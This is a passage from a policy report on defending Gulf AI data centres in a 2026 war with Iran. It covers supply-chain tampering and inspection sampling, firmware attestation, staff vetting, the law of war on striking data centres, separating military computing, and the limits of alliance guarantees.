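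Other checks could have worked. A visit to the supposed manufacturer would have shown that it did not make pagers. A buyer who checked would have found the battery too heavy for the energy it stored, because the explosive took up space meant for battery material. Cutting open one pack and comparing it with a battery from another source might have exposed the operation, since the saboteurs had altered the entire consignment.

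Provenance records, which log where a product came from and who handled it, would have helped less, because the attackers controlled the supplier and could have falsified them. Ownership checks have a similar weakness, because a front company can name a respectable director and hide who gives the orders. This matters in the UAE, where Iranian buyers have long used trading companies to evade sanctions. An operator should therefore check a supplier's claims independently, by calling the manufacturer on a number the supplier did not provide and visiting the factory.

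Saboteurs can also tamper with genuine equipment on its way to the customer. A 2010 National Security Agency document leaked by Edward Snowden describes how American agents intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the packages on. Tamper-evident seals and escorted shipments make such tampering harder, and a Gulf government has reason to use them for American equipment too.

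### Signed firmware and attestation

Firmware is the software that starts a device and controls its hardware. A manufacturer can sign it with a secret key. The device holds a matching public key and rejects firmware with an invalid signature, which stops a technician or an intruder from loading an altered version.

However, a signature only shows who approved the firmware. In 2020 Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the signed update. Anyone who steals a manufacturer's signing key can also produce malicious firmware that its devices will accept.

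Attestation lets a device prove which software it is running. As a server starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, like the one that reveals tampering with an AI model. A security chip combines each hash with the previous result:

*R*ₙ = *H*(*R*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ),

where *m*ₙ is the hash of the latest piece of software, ‖ means joining the two values, and *H* is the function that produces a new hash. The final *R* changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders a single piece.

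The operator's checking system then sends the server a random number, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The security chip signs this number together with the final *R*, using a key that should never leave the chip. If *R* matches an approved value, the operator lets the server join the network. A data centre can run this check automatically every time a server starts.

Attestation cannot detect a flaw in approved software or an explosive in a battery. An attacker with physical access may also be able to steal the key. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a processor and its memory and extracted the keys that some Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. The attacker has to open the server, so a data centre that relies on attestation still needs guards and locked cabinets. Many chiller and switchgear controllers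 do not support attestation at all.

### How many servers to inspect

An operator can look for physical tampering by opening some servers and comparing them with one it knows to be sound. Random sampling finds widespread sabotage easily but is poor at finding a few altered machines. If *K* of *N* servers are tampered with and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one is approximately

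1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴷ.

Suppose saboteurs have altered 10 of 100,000 servers. Inspecting 1,000 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of finding at least one altered server. A 95% chance requires inspecting about 26,000.

| Altered servers among 100,000 | Chance of finding one in 1,000 inspections | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 25,900 |
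| 100 | 63% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises an altered server. If inspectors miss half of them, a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered servers requires about 52,000 inspections. Even the 26,000 inspections needed if they miss none would take 29 people a year, at two hours each. Opening that many servers would also damage some and give a dishonest inspector an opportunity to tamper with others.

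Operators can improve their odds of finding altered servers by choosing which ones to inspect. If all ten altered servers came in a shipment of 1,000 that was delayed in transit, inspecting that shipment would find them at 1% of the cost of inspecting everything. Weighing every server and measuring its power use could identify others worth opening. None of these checks would reliably expose a malicious circuit hidden inside a chip with billions of transistors. To avoid such chips, buyers depend largely on the security of the designer and the factory.

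Power and cooling equipment is much easier to inspect than servers, because a site has far fewer of these machines. If a 200 MW site has 60 chillers and a few dozen large circuit breakers, engineers can examine every one. They should inspect this equipment first, because a single altered breaker can also do more damage than an altered server.

### Power equipment, batteries and building controls

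Batteries pose a fire risk even without explosives. In September 2025 a lithium battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down more than 600 public systems and destroyed one storage service that had no backup. The fire began while workers were moving the batteries and was not sabotage, but altered firmware that let batteries overcharge or hid rising temperatures could cause a similar one. Buyers can test sample packs until they fail, and install temperature sensors and cut-off switches that do not depend on the battery maker's software.

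Chinese companies supply much of the world's solar and battery equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Its sources were anonymous and did not say that anyone had used the devices for sabotage. A hidden radio could let an attacker bypass the site's firewall. Engineers can look for one by opening sample units and by running equipment in a shielded room while they listen for signals. The second test would miss a radio that stays silent until a chosen date.

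Chinese equipment may also help to power the UAE's AI campus, which is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, is building a solar and battery project meant to supply 1 GW around the clock. It chose three Chinese suppliers, CATL for the batteries and Jinko Solar and JA Solar for the panels. The project will feed Abu Dhabi's grid, and no public contract appears to tie it directly to the campus. G42 does not appear to have published its suppliers of switchgear, backup batteries and building controls, so it is unclear whether any of that equipment is Chinese.

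Gulf buyers should vet equipment by the damage it could do, wherever it comes from. Chinese origin is not evidence that Iran could sabotage the equipment, and China has large commercial interests in the Gulf. Banning Chinese products would raise costs and still leave equipment from other countries open to attack. The industrial controllers that Iranian-affiliated hackers disrupted in the United States in 2026 came from American, French and German manufacturers.

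They can also limit what one hidden fault can disable. A site with two complete power systems may lose both if they use the same model of controller and its firmware is flawed. Buying the second system from another manufacturer avoids this common-cause failure, although staff then have to learn two systems and stock more kinds of parts. Spares need the same checks as the equipment they will replace.

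Vetting is most likely to become lax after an attack. An operator with a damaged site may accept chillers from an unfamiliar dealer because the usual manufacturer needs months to deliver. Approving several suppliers and inspecting spares before any attack would make it easier to turn down unfamiliar dealers.

### Contractors and staff

Construction workers can compromise a building before its owner moves in. In the 1980s American officials found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States eventually removed the top floors and had its own workers rebuild them. Data centre builders can avoid such repairs by photographing walls and cable ducts before closing them, and by using separately vetted crews for the most sensitive rooms.

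Background checks verify a person's identity, work history, criminal record and finances against independent records. They can catch a false name or an undeclared link to a hostile organisation. They are difficult in the Gulf because most private-sector workers come from abroad, so employers must rely on records from many countries. Subcontractors may also replace workers at short notice. Each replacement needs a check before entering the site, even if that delays the work.

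Even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people when saboteurs are rare. Suppose a campus employs 10,000 workers, five of whom are saboteurs, and a check flags 80% of saboteurs and 2% of everyone else. It would flag four saboteurs and about 200 innocent workers, and miss one saboteur. Only about 2% of the people it flagged would be saboteurs. Dismissing all of them would be unfair and would deprive the site of many skilled workers, so investigators need to follow up each case.

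A hostile intelligence service can also recruit someone after the background check. Since 2024 Israeli prosecutors have charged dozens of people with carrying out paid tasks for Iran. Many were Israeli citizens whom Iranian agents had contacted online. The agents gave them simple jobs at first, such as spraying graffiti, then asked for photographs of sensitive sites or more serious acts. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to who might become a saboteur. Employers need to repeat checks and give workers a way to report threats or offers of money without losing their jobs or visas.

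Limiting access reduces the harm any one person can do. A cleaner does not need to enter the switch rooms, and an electrician working on one power system does not need access to its backup. Two people should be present for work that could shut down a hall, and someone from outside the contractor's team should check the result. Two agents could still work together, but a hostile intelligence service would have to recruit both and get them assigned to the same job.

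No public report from the 2026 war appears to describe an agent or a tampered part inside a Gulf data centre, but operators may not have recognised one. After an unexplained failure, engineers should not return the broken part to the supplier until they have compared it with a sound one and found out who last worked on it.

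## Separating military from civilian computing

A data centre's customers can put it in danger. If an air force uses software in a commercial data centre to choose targets, its enemy may have a lawful reason to bomb that data centre. Keeping military computing away from the machines that serve banks, hospitals and ordinary companies gives an enemy less reason, and less legal ground, to attack civilian sites.

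### The law on attacking a data centre

The law of war divides objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An attacker in doubt about a normally civilian building must treat it as civilian.

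Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March strikes, applies these conditions to computing. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs military AI clearly contributes to military action, while one that only stores personnel records for the US Army's park rangers does not. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the building itself has to serve the military. It also isn't enough that a company once trained a model there if soldiers now run that model elsewhere.

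Even when a building is a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a weapon or target likely to cause less civilian harm.

Article 58 also requires each side, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. If a defender fails to do this, the attacker is still bound by its own obligations.

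All six GCC states joined the Protocol between 1983 and 1988. Iran and the United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The Protocol applies only between states that have joined it, so customary law governs Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), customary law defines a military objective in nearly the same way as the Protocol and places the same basic duties on attackers and defenders. The legal argument about the March strikes is therefore mostly about what the data centres were being used for.

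### The dispute over Amazon's sites

Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that Iran had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in its enemies' military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Taken literally, Fars's explanation counts against Iran because, as Just Security points out, an attacker has to establish a building's military role before attacking it.

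According to Tech Policy Press, Iranian state media also gave a more specific reason, saying that the American military was using AI systems on Amazon's cloud, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. News organisations have reported that American forces used Claude during the campaign, and Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. But that cloud has sites in many countries, so this does not show that the software ran in Bahrain or the UAE.

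Some commentators nevertheless present military use of the Gulf sites as fact. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* states that the Amazon infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also "processing targeting data for U.S. military operations", but cites no evidence. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) makes the claim in almost the same words. It relies on the reports about Claude, including Kahn's article, although Kahn wrote that nobody knew whether the strikes had affected American military computing. The two commentaries therefore do not independently confirm the claim.

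American rules make the claim less likely but do not disprove it. Cloud companies working for the Pentagon must store its data in the United States or on military premises unless an authorised official allows otherwise. According to Just Security, any military use of the Gulf sites would more probably have involved running AI close to the fighting, to avoid delays. However, a signal takes only about a fifth of a second to travel from the Gulf to the American east coast and back. That delay would hardly affect an intelligence analyst's work, though it might affect a system that guides interceptors.

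The UAE and Bahrain are themselves in an armed conflict with Iran, so work for their own forces, not only for those of the United States, could make a data centre a military objective. *Clouds of war* (2026), by the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, found no public information that could establish whether the three sites were contributing to military operations. The Intercept (2026) also found their use unclear.

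### A few military servers in a civilian hall

Suppose a data hall contains 10,000 servers, of which 40 run software that picks targets for an air force and the rest serve banks and hospitals. The 40 servers contribute to military action, and destroying them would probably give the enemy a definite advantage. The prevailing view is that this makes the whole building a military objective.

Lawyers disagree about how much a data centre's non-military servers count when an attacker weighs civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target and exclude its civilian parts from the calculation. The ICRC would include every server that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Under both approaches, the attacker counts foreseeable deaths and injuries, for example if a hospital lost a critical system, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stops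 working.

Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that a drone cannot hit particular servers without destroying those around them, so an attack on a hall with both military and civilian servers may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Their argument draws partly on a rule about cyberattacks, which may be able to disable the military servers alone. If no narrower attack is possible, most lawyers would instead ask whether the civilian harm was excessive. A bank that shares a hall with an air force should therefore not count on the stricter view prevailing.

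Just Security argues that if a backup of the targeting software runs in another city, destroying one hall gives the enemy only a small advantage, which makes the harm to civilians harder to justify. UNIDIR maintains that the assessment of military advantage must disregard such backups. On that view, an air force does not improve the legal protection of its civilian neighbours by copying its software elsewhere.

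Ordinary cloud software can spread the problem to other buildings. Most clouds keep customers apart with access controls and virtual machines, which are software computers that share physical servers. The provider's software decides where each virtual machine runs. If it places *v* military machines at random among *b* buildings of equal size, the chance that a particular building receives at least one is

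1 − (1 − 1/*b*)ᵛ.

If 40 military machines were spread at random across ten buildings, each building would have a 98.5% chance of holding at least one, so almost every building would do some military work. If the operator confined all 40 to one building, the other nine would do none.

### A campus that may serve the military later

Article 52(2) covers an object's purpose, meaning its intended future use, as well as its present use. An enemy could therefore lawfully attack an unfinished campus in some circumstances, but not merely because the military might use it. Just Security would require near certainty that it will. Moffet and Travers give the example of a site whose owner has explicitly contracted to host military AI.

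For Stargate UAE, the leases therefore matter more than the tenants' other business. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, but that does not make a campus in Abu Dhabi a military objective. A lease reserving part of the campus for the Emirati air force might make it one, even before any servers were installed. The UAE's armed forces can now import advanced American chips without a licence, so the UAE has to decide where to install them.

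It is also cheaper to decide early, while most of the 5 GW campus is unbuilt, because planners can put military computing elsewhere without moving any customers. If they don't decide, Iran can say it expects the military to use the campus, and G42 will have little evidence to the contrary.

### A commercial site beside an air base

Stargate UAE is reportedly near Al Dhafra Air Base, but being near a base does not make a commercial data centre a military objective. The word "location" in Article 52(2) covers places that are militarily useful in themselves, such as a mountain pass or a bridge. Moffet and Travers would also count a data centre inside a secure military area that supplies nearby forces with computing. A campus outside such an area that serves only commercial customers meets neither description.

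The campus is still in more danger than it would be elsewhere, because Iran may lawfully attack the base and some weapons will miss. If half of a missile's shots land within 500 metres of the aim point, the share landing more than *r* metres away is roughly

2^(−(*r*/500)²).

About 6% of missiles would land more than one kilometre from their target, but only one in 65,000 would land more than two kilometres away. A modest distance therefore protects well against ordinary misses, but much less well against missiles that break up or are damaged by an interceptor. Legally, damage to the campus in such cases is incidental harm, which is unlawful only if the attacker should have expected it to be excessive or could feasibly have avoided it.

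The duty to keep civilian objects away from military objectives also applies to the UAE. A government can follow that duty more easily when choosing a site for a new campus than when moving an old neighbourhood. Moving Stargate's first phase is probably no longer feasible, but the UAE could still build later phases away from Al Dhafra air base. It would have to weigh the benefit of distance against losing whatever protection the base's air defences provide.

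Air-defence weapons at a campus also put its data halls at risk. Iran may lawfully attack a gun crew or an interceptor battery wherever it stands, and the attack could incidentally damage data halls nearby. A civilian building does not become a military objective just because it is defended, but it could become one if a radar on its roof feeds the air force's national network, because the building would then be helping the military. Weapons and radars should therefore stand on their own land outside the fence, with a separate power supply.

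### What separation requires

The most reliable method is to give the armed forces their own data centres. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and operational plans in a Defense Integrated Data Center, and Just Security notes that a North Korean attack on it did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes modular data centres for the Pentagon, which can put them in places with little infrastructure. In the UAE, the mountain sites that officials are considering for military data could also keep it separate from civilian computing.

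A military data centre needs its own substation, cooling plant and fibre route as well as its own building. If it shared a substation with a civilian campus, an enemy could argue that the substation was also a military objective because it supplied a military user. The same applies to a shared cooling plant or fibre route. At Stargate UAE's price of about $30 million per megawatt, a 10 MW military data centre would cost about $300 million.

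Armed forces also give up some capability when they leave the commercial cloud. Israel argues that large technology companies provide computing power and storage that its government could not get from state-owned data centres alone. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, add that separation may not be feasible when a government buys an ordinary commercial service. They suggest labelling military work and sending it through different infrastructure. A provider could program its cloud to stop jobs labelled as military from running in civilian buildings. If separation is impossible, Just Security suggests at least keeping military work out of the data centres that support health care and banking.

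Contracts can exclude military users from a site. The exclusion should cover resellers and subtenants, and it should be based on the work being done rather than who the customer is. Excluding a private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army matters more than excluding an army clinic that stores its appointments. The host government must also accept the exclusion. Hickey and colleagues warn that governments may requisition facilities in an emergency. If the armed forces took over part of a data centre in wartime, the building could lose its civilian status.

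A contract does little if nobody checks how customers use the servers. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft acted after journalists exposed the practice. It said its review relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data.

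An independent auditor could compare the customer list with bills, network traffic and the location of each customer's machines, then visit the site to look for equipment missing from the records. These checks would reveal a large military customer but could miss a small one using a front company, especially if the work was encrypted. The auditor would have to return regularly, because a customer can move software into a data centre within minutes.

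No public scheme appears to exist for certifying that a commercial data centre does no military work. G42 could adapt its planned chip-tracking system to do this, but Iran would hardly trust a certificate from G42 or Washington, so the auditor would need to come from a country that both sides accept. The auditor should publish only the result, because the customer list and site plans could help an attacker.

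Hickey and colleagues also recommend announcing that a site is civilian and describing the harm an attack could cause. An attacker that knows a hospital depends on a building has to take that into account and cannot later claim ignorance. But a company that declares some of its sites civilian draws suspicion to the others. An enemy that wants to cause economic damage could also use the description to choose its target.

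Declaring a site civilian has failed to protect even hospitals. During the Syrian war, the United Nations gave Russia and other military powers the coordinates of hospitals so that their forces could avoid them. Aircraft later bombed some of those hospitals, and a UN inquiry in 2020 found it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of the attacks it examined.

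The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a cryptographic marker that identifies the computers of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations as protected. It announced a prototype deployment in July 2026. The emblem could help hackers who respect the law avoid those computers, but it would not stop a drone attack. Ordinary commercial data centres would not qualify for it.

### Whether Iran would respect the separation

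The main objection to separation is that Iran attacks data centres to cause economic damage, and will do so regardless of what runs inside them. Iran's statements largely support this. Iran has given different reasons for treating a site as a target, and separation fully addresses only one.

| Statement in 2026 | Reason for attacking | Would separating military work remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|
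| Fars on the Bahrain strike, March | The site's suspected military role | Yes, if Iran believed it |
| List of 18 companies, late March | The companies' technology helps American and Israeli attacks | Only if each company stopped such work everywhere |
| Zolfaghari's video, 3 April | American shareholders, if the United States bombs Iranian power plants | No |
| Ghalibaf's post, 18 October | The company aids "invasions or killing children" | Only if the company stopped such work everywhere |
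| Rezaei's interview, 29 November | American economic interests, if the war resumes | No |

In late March, channels linked to the IRGC accused the 18 companies of enabling American and Israeli operations (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports their reasoning that American cloud and AI platforms make precision strikes possible. That reasoning covers a company's technology as a whole, whereas the legal test applies to a particular building.

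Iran's April threat against Stargate UAE did not depend on the site's military use. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened to attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination facilities, as Trump had threatened. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) confirms the condition about power plants. The reference to companies with "American shareholders" comes from *Iran Threatens Retaliatory Strike on Stargate AI Project in UAE*, a post on the personal blog Another Day in the Empire. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran has not joined it, and states disagree about whether customary law also forbids them.

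Ghalibaf's October post, quoted in AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*, singled out companies that help invasions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all hold Pentagon cloud contracts, so all four could fit his description even if their Gulf sites served only banks. A Gulf government would have to turn away the companies themselves to satisfy him.

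Four days before Ghalibaf's post, *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, had stressed the billions in investment that another American attack would put at risk. In November, Rezaei, the security chief, said Iran "will strike American economic targets" if the war resumes, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers, disgruntled US residents send addresses*. He also told CNN that no American family's "investments and wealth" would escape the effects, Cook reported. This threat covers a purely civilian campus with American investors as much as a military one.

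The ICRC and most states hold that economic value alone does not make a building a military objective. The United States takes a broader view and accepts attacks on some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities. Iran could try to use that argument against American data centres, but it would still have to show that a particular campus in Abu Dhabi sustained the American war effort.

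American and Israeli conduct has also weakened the case for treating data centres as protected. Their forces reportedly bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March, and the digital rights group SMEX says one was reportedly linked to the IRGC. An attack on an IRGC data centre could be lawful. If the other served only civilians, Iran could accuse its enemies of ignoring the distinction between military and civilian sites that they want it to respect.

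Even so, Iran's motives may not all be economic. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Iran may have had several aims in March. If Iran chooses among many American sites partly by their military value, separation could make a civilian site less attractive. It would also make an attack harder to justify to governments whose support Iran wants. Neither effect is strong enough to replace shelters or air defences.

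Separation protects civilians more reliably when Iran is aiming at a military target. If the Emirati air force has its own data centre, with its own power and cables, Iran can destroy it without shutting down a hospital. The air force's site would be an obvious target and would need the strongest protection the UAE could give.

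## Alliances, guarantees and deterrence

Gulf governments cannot control whether the United States resumes the war, but they can look for allies who would help defend their data centres or punish an attacker, and try to reach an understanding with Iran. Several had security agreements with the United States when the war began, but these differ greatly in what they oblige Washington to do.

### Treaties, promises, bases and arms sales

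A mutual-defence treaty obliges each member to help another that is attacked, but even the strongest treaties leave some discretion. Article 5 of the NATO treaty requires each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", which need not be military. A formal treaty with the United States is also hard to obtain because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

An executive promise needs only a president's signature, and the next president can withdraw it. A basing agreement lets foreign forces use ports and airfields but does not oblige them to defend the host. An arms sale does not oblige the seller to send troops to defend the buyer.

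| Arrangement | Type | Duty after an attack | Does it name data centres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Qatar, 2025 | Executive promise | Take "lawful and appropriate measures" | No, but it covers "critical infrastructure" |
| US-Saudi defence agreement, 2025 | Executive agreement on military access and cost-sharing, with separate arms sales | None in the White House summary | Not in the summary |
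| Bahrain's agreement with the US, 2023 | Binding agreement, but not a Senate-approved treaty | Meet at once and decide on a response | No, but it covers network security |
| US-UAE defence partnership, 2024–25 | Political partnership, alongside a basing agreement | None made public | Apparently not |
| Saudi-Pakistani pact, 2025 | Mutual-defence pact | Treat the attack as aggression against both | Not in the joint statement |
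| GCC joint defence agreement, 2000 | Mutual-defence treaty | Treat the attack as aggression against all | No |

President Trump signed the executive order *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* on 29 September 2025, about three weeks after Israel bombed a Hamas meeting in Doha. Under the order, the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security. The response may be diplomatic, economic or military. The order also requires joint contingency planning but gives Qatar no right it could enforce in court. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* describes the explicit guarantee as unprecedented for an Arab country, but notes that the next president could easily reverse it.

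Qatar could argue that a large data centre is critical infrastructure, a term the order does not define. Qatar would find it harder to argue that a cyberattack is an "armed attack". A missile strike on a data centre clearly qualifies, but malicious software that stops the chillers may not.

Bahrain's agreement, known as C-SIPA, is more detailed. If one party faces external aggression or the threat of it, Article II requires all of them to "immediately meet at the most senior levels" and decide on a response. The United Kingdom joined in June 2025, so the full text appears in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2026). Dent, of the Washington Institute think tank, reports that many people call Article II "Article 4.5", which places it between NATO's Article 4, on consultation, and Article 5, on collective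 defence.

The White House called C-SIPA a "binding international agreement" but not a treaty, according to *The United States and Bahrain Sign Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The agreement therefore did not need Senate approval. A party may withdraw with six months' notice once the agreement has been in force for five years.

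Article IV of C-SIPA comes closest to protecting data centres. It commits the parties to develop and share standards for securing networks, software and hardware against intruders who could "disrupt infrastructure or maliciously route data". The parties could add data centres by mutual written agreement, without negotiating a new pact. They could also invite other Gulf states to join.

The US-Saudi agreement of November 2025 is harder to classify because neither government appears to have published its text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes easier access for American defence firms and Saudi contributions to American costs, but no duty to defend the kingdom. The separate arms package includes future deliveries of F-35 fighters and nearly 300 tanks. According to CFR, an American think tank, the agreement also expands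 American military access. The Soufan Center's *Saudi De-Facto Leader MBS Visit Cements Strategic Ties to Washington* (2025) refers to an American agreement to defend Saudi Arabia, which goes further than the White House summary. The two governments signed a memorandum on AI the same day, but the White House summary mentions only access to American systems and protecting the technology from foreign influence.

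The UAE, which has the largest planned AI campus in the Gulf, has a weaker and less formal public guarantee from the United States than Qatar or Bahrain. The Biden administration named it a "major defense partner" in September 2024, and in May 2025 the two governments signed a letter of intent to develop the partnership. The partnership's published aims include training, exercises and industrial cooperation. A separate agreement, in force since 2019, covers American forces in the country.

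Saudi Arabia also signed a pact with Pakistan in September 2025 that treats aggression against either country as aggression against both, according to the joint statement quoted in the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan, KSA sign ‘Strategic Mutual Defence Agreement’* (2025). Officials cited in the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Extends Nuclear Deterrence to Saudi Arabia* (2025) say that Pakistan's nuclear weapons now protect Saudi Arabia, but the Belfer Center at Harvard sees the pact as formalising an old alliance, not as providing a nuclear umbrella. This disagreement matters little for data centres, because a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to sabotage of a transformer yard would not be credible.

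### What allies delivered in 2026

Iran first attacked Bahrain on 28 February. Bahrain, the United States and the United Kingdom held consultations under Article II five days later, on 5 March, after drones had damaged Amazon's Bahrain site. Bahrain's national security adviser spoke with the head of US Central Command and the chief of the British armed forces. In its statement, the Kingdom of Bahrain (2026) reported a shared commitment to confront aggression but announced no troops, aircraft or interceptors. Allies may have sent some without saying so, but the public evidence shows only that the clause led to consultations.

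The US order promising to protect Qatar is hard to assess because the United States was already fighting Iran when Iran attacked Qatar. American forces would have defended their own base at Al Udeid with or without the order. The order did not prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. Iranian strikes stopped gas production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main export plant.

The most useful help came from arms sales and military operations that no defence guarantee required. Gulf crews relied largely on interceptors their governments had bought, and American and Israeli strikes on Iranian launchers left the crews fewer missiles to stop. But those strikes were part of the campaign that had prompted Iran to attack the Gulf, so they were not simply a benefit of alliance.

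The clearest case of foreign air-defence help was the Iron Dome system that Israel reportedly sent to the UAE, though no public treaty obliged it to. The UAE's relations with Israel, established under the Abraham Accords of 2020, probably made this possible but may also have made the UAE a more attractive target.

None of these arrangements involves Ukraine, whose crews have more practice against Shaheds than any other country's. A Gulf state that wants Ukrainian instructors or interceptor drones at its data centres needs a separate agreement. Ukraine needs its best crews at home, so training Emirati or Saudi teams would be more dependable than borrowing Ukrainian ones.

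The GCC states have publicly supported one another throughout the war. *One Gulf, one stance* (Ata, 2026) reports that in July they declared that an attack on one member was an attack on all. This repeated the central promise of their 2000 agreement. After Iranian drones attacked a base in Bahrain in November, GCC Secretary-General Jasem Albudaiwi again expressed solidarity and asked the UN Security Council to act, but his statement did not offer Bahrain any forces.

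Sharing radar data would be more useful to a data centre than a declaration. After the Israeli strike on Doha in 2025, GCC defence ministers agreed to send a common air picture to all their operations centres and to speed up work on a joint warning system for ballistic missiles. Gulf governments have published little about how well this worked in 2026. Sharing could help greatly against drones. A Shahed needs more than two hours to fly the 420 or so kilometres from Bahrain to Riyadh, so a warning from Bahrain would give crews at a Saudi data centre ample time to prepare.

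Soliman wants future defence arrangements, whether with Washington or among the Gulf states, to give computing infrastructure the same priority as energy facilities. Marks similarly argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that existing air-defence plans should include data centres instead of treating them as commercial property. A useful clause would list the sites, say who supplies warning data and crews, and set which sites to defend first when interceptors run short. Without such details, adding data centres to a promise of consultation would change little.

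The published texts also do not require Washington to consult Gulf governments before it starts a war. Joseph Farsakh of CSIS writes that those governments had no meaningful say before the first strikes on Iran. Advance warning would have given cloud customers time to copy data abroad and operators time to prepare their sites. American commanders might refuse to give such warning for fear of leaks, but even a general alert a few days ahead would help.

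### Do American data centres protect their hosts?

Supporters of closer ties argue that American data centres give Washington a reason to defend the Gulf. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as a new source of Gulf importance to the United States, alongside oil, shipping lanes and bases. As an argument about safety, this depends on four premises:

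1. American companies and the American government would lose something important if Iran destroyed the sites.
2. Washington would respond by defending the sites or punishing Iran.
3. Iran expects that response.
4. Iran would rather leave the sites alone than face it.

The first premise is weaker than the headline investments suggest. Soliman notes that Gulf states often provide the capital for these projects, which greatly reduces the risk to American companies. An Emirati fund that pays for a building attracts an American tenant but also bears much of the loss if the building burns. Washington has more at stake in the scarce chips, the AI models and the services that American companies run there than in the buildings.

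The United States has not always retaliated with force when it had a large stake. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais, cutting output by 5.7 million barrels a day. The United States blamed Iran and imposed more sanctions, and it sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but it did not bomb Iran. The American stake in Gulf oil did not prevent the attack, though it brought Saudi Arabia more protection afterwards.

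In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, Kuwait gave Washington a more direct stake by placing 11 of its oil tankers under the American flag, and the US Navy began to escort them. On the first convoy, the tanker *Bridgeton* struck a mine. In October an Iranian missile hit another reflagged tanker, the *Sea Isle City*, and the Navy destroyed two Iranian oil platforms in response. Kuwait got the protection it wanted, but the American flag did not stop Iran from attacking.

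The opposing argument starts from the same American stake and reaches the opposite conclusion. It also has four premises:

1. Iran wants to make war expensive for the United States.
2. Its missiles and drones cannot reliably reach American territory, but they can reach American property in the Gulf.
3. Data centres are valuable, easy to find and easier to damage than a military base.
4. Iran expects that the damage, or the fear of it, will change American policy.

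Iranian officials openly accept most of this. In October, Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) presented Rezaei's threat against data centres and AI sites as Iran's response to any new attack. In November, Rezaei predicted a "massive collapse" of American financial markets. Stephen N R interprets that warning as an attempt to make restarting the war more economically and politically damaging. The sites serve this purpose better as targets the more Washington values them.

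The main disagreement is about what Iran wants when it considers an attack. If it wants to keep the United States out of a fight, American ownership of a data centre should discourage an attack. Once the United States is bombing Iran, American ownership becomes a reason to strike. It could therefore make a data centre safer in peacetime but put it in more danger during a war.

Farsakh argues more broadly that alignment with Washington increased the Gulf states' exposure. In his view, Iran hit the UAE hardest because it had joined the Abraham Accords and worked closely with Israeli intelligence, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance and suffered less. Emirati officials have drawn a different lesson. Ambassador Yousef al-Otaiba told a conference in Washington in May that on American technology "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it", Soliman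 reported. Otaiba had a strong incentive to reassure investors there.

Official counts make it possible to test Farsakh's claim for three states. The distances are approximate.

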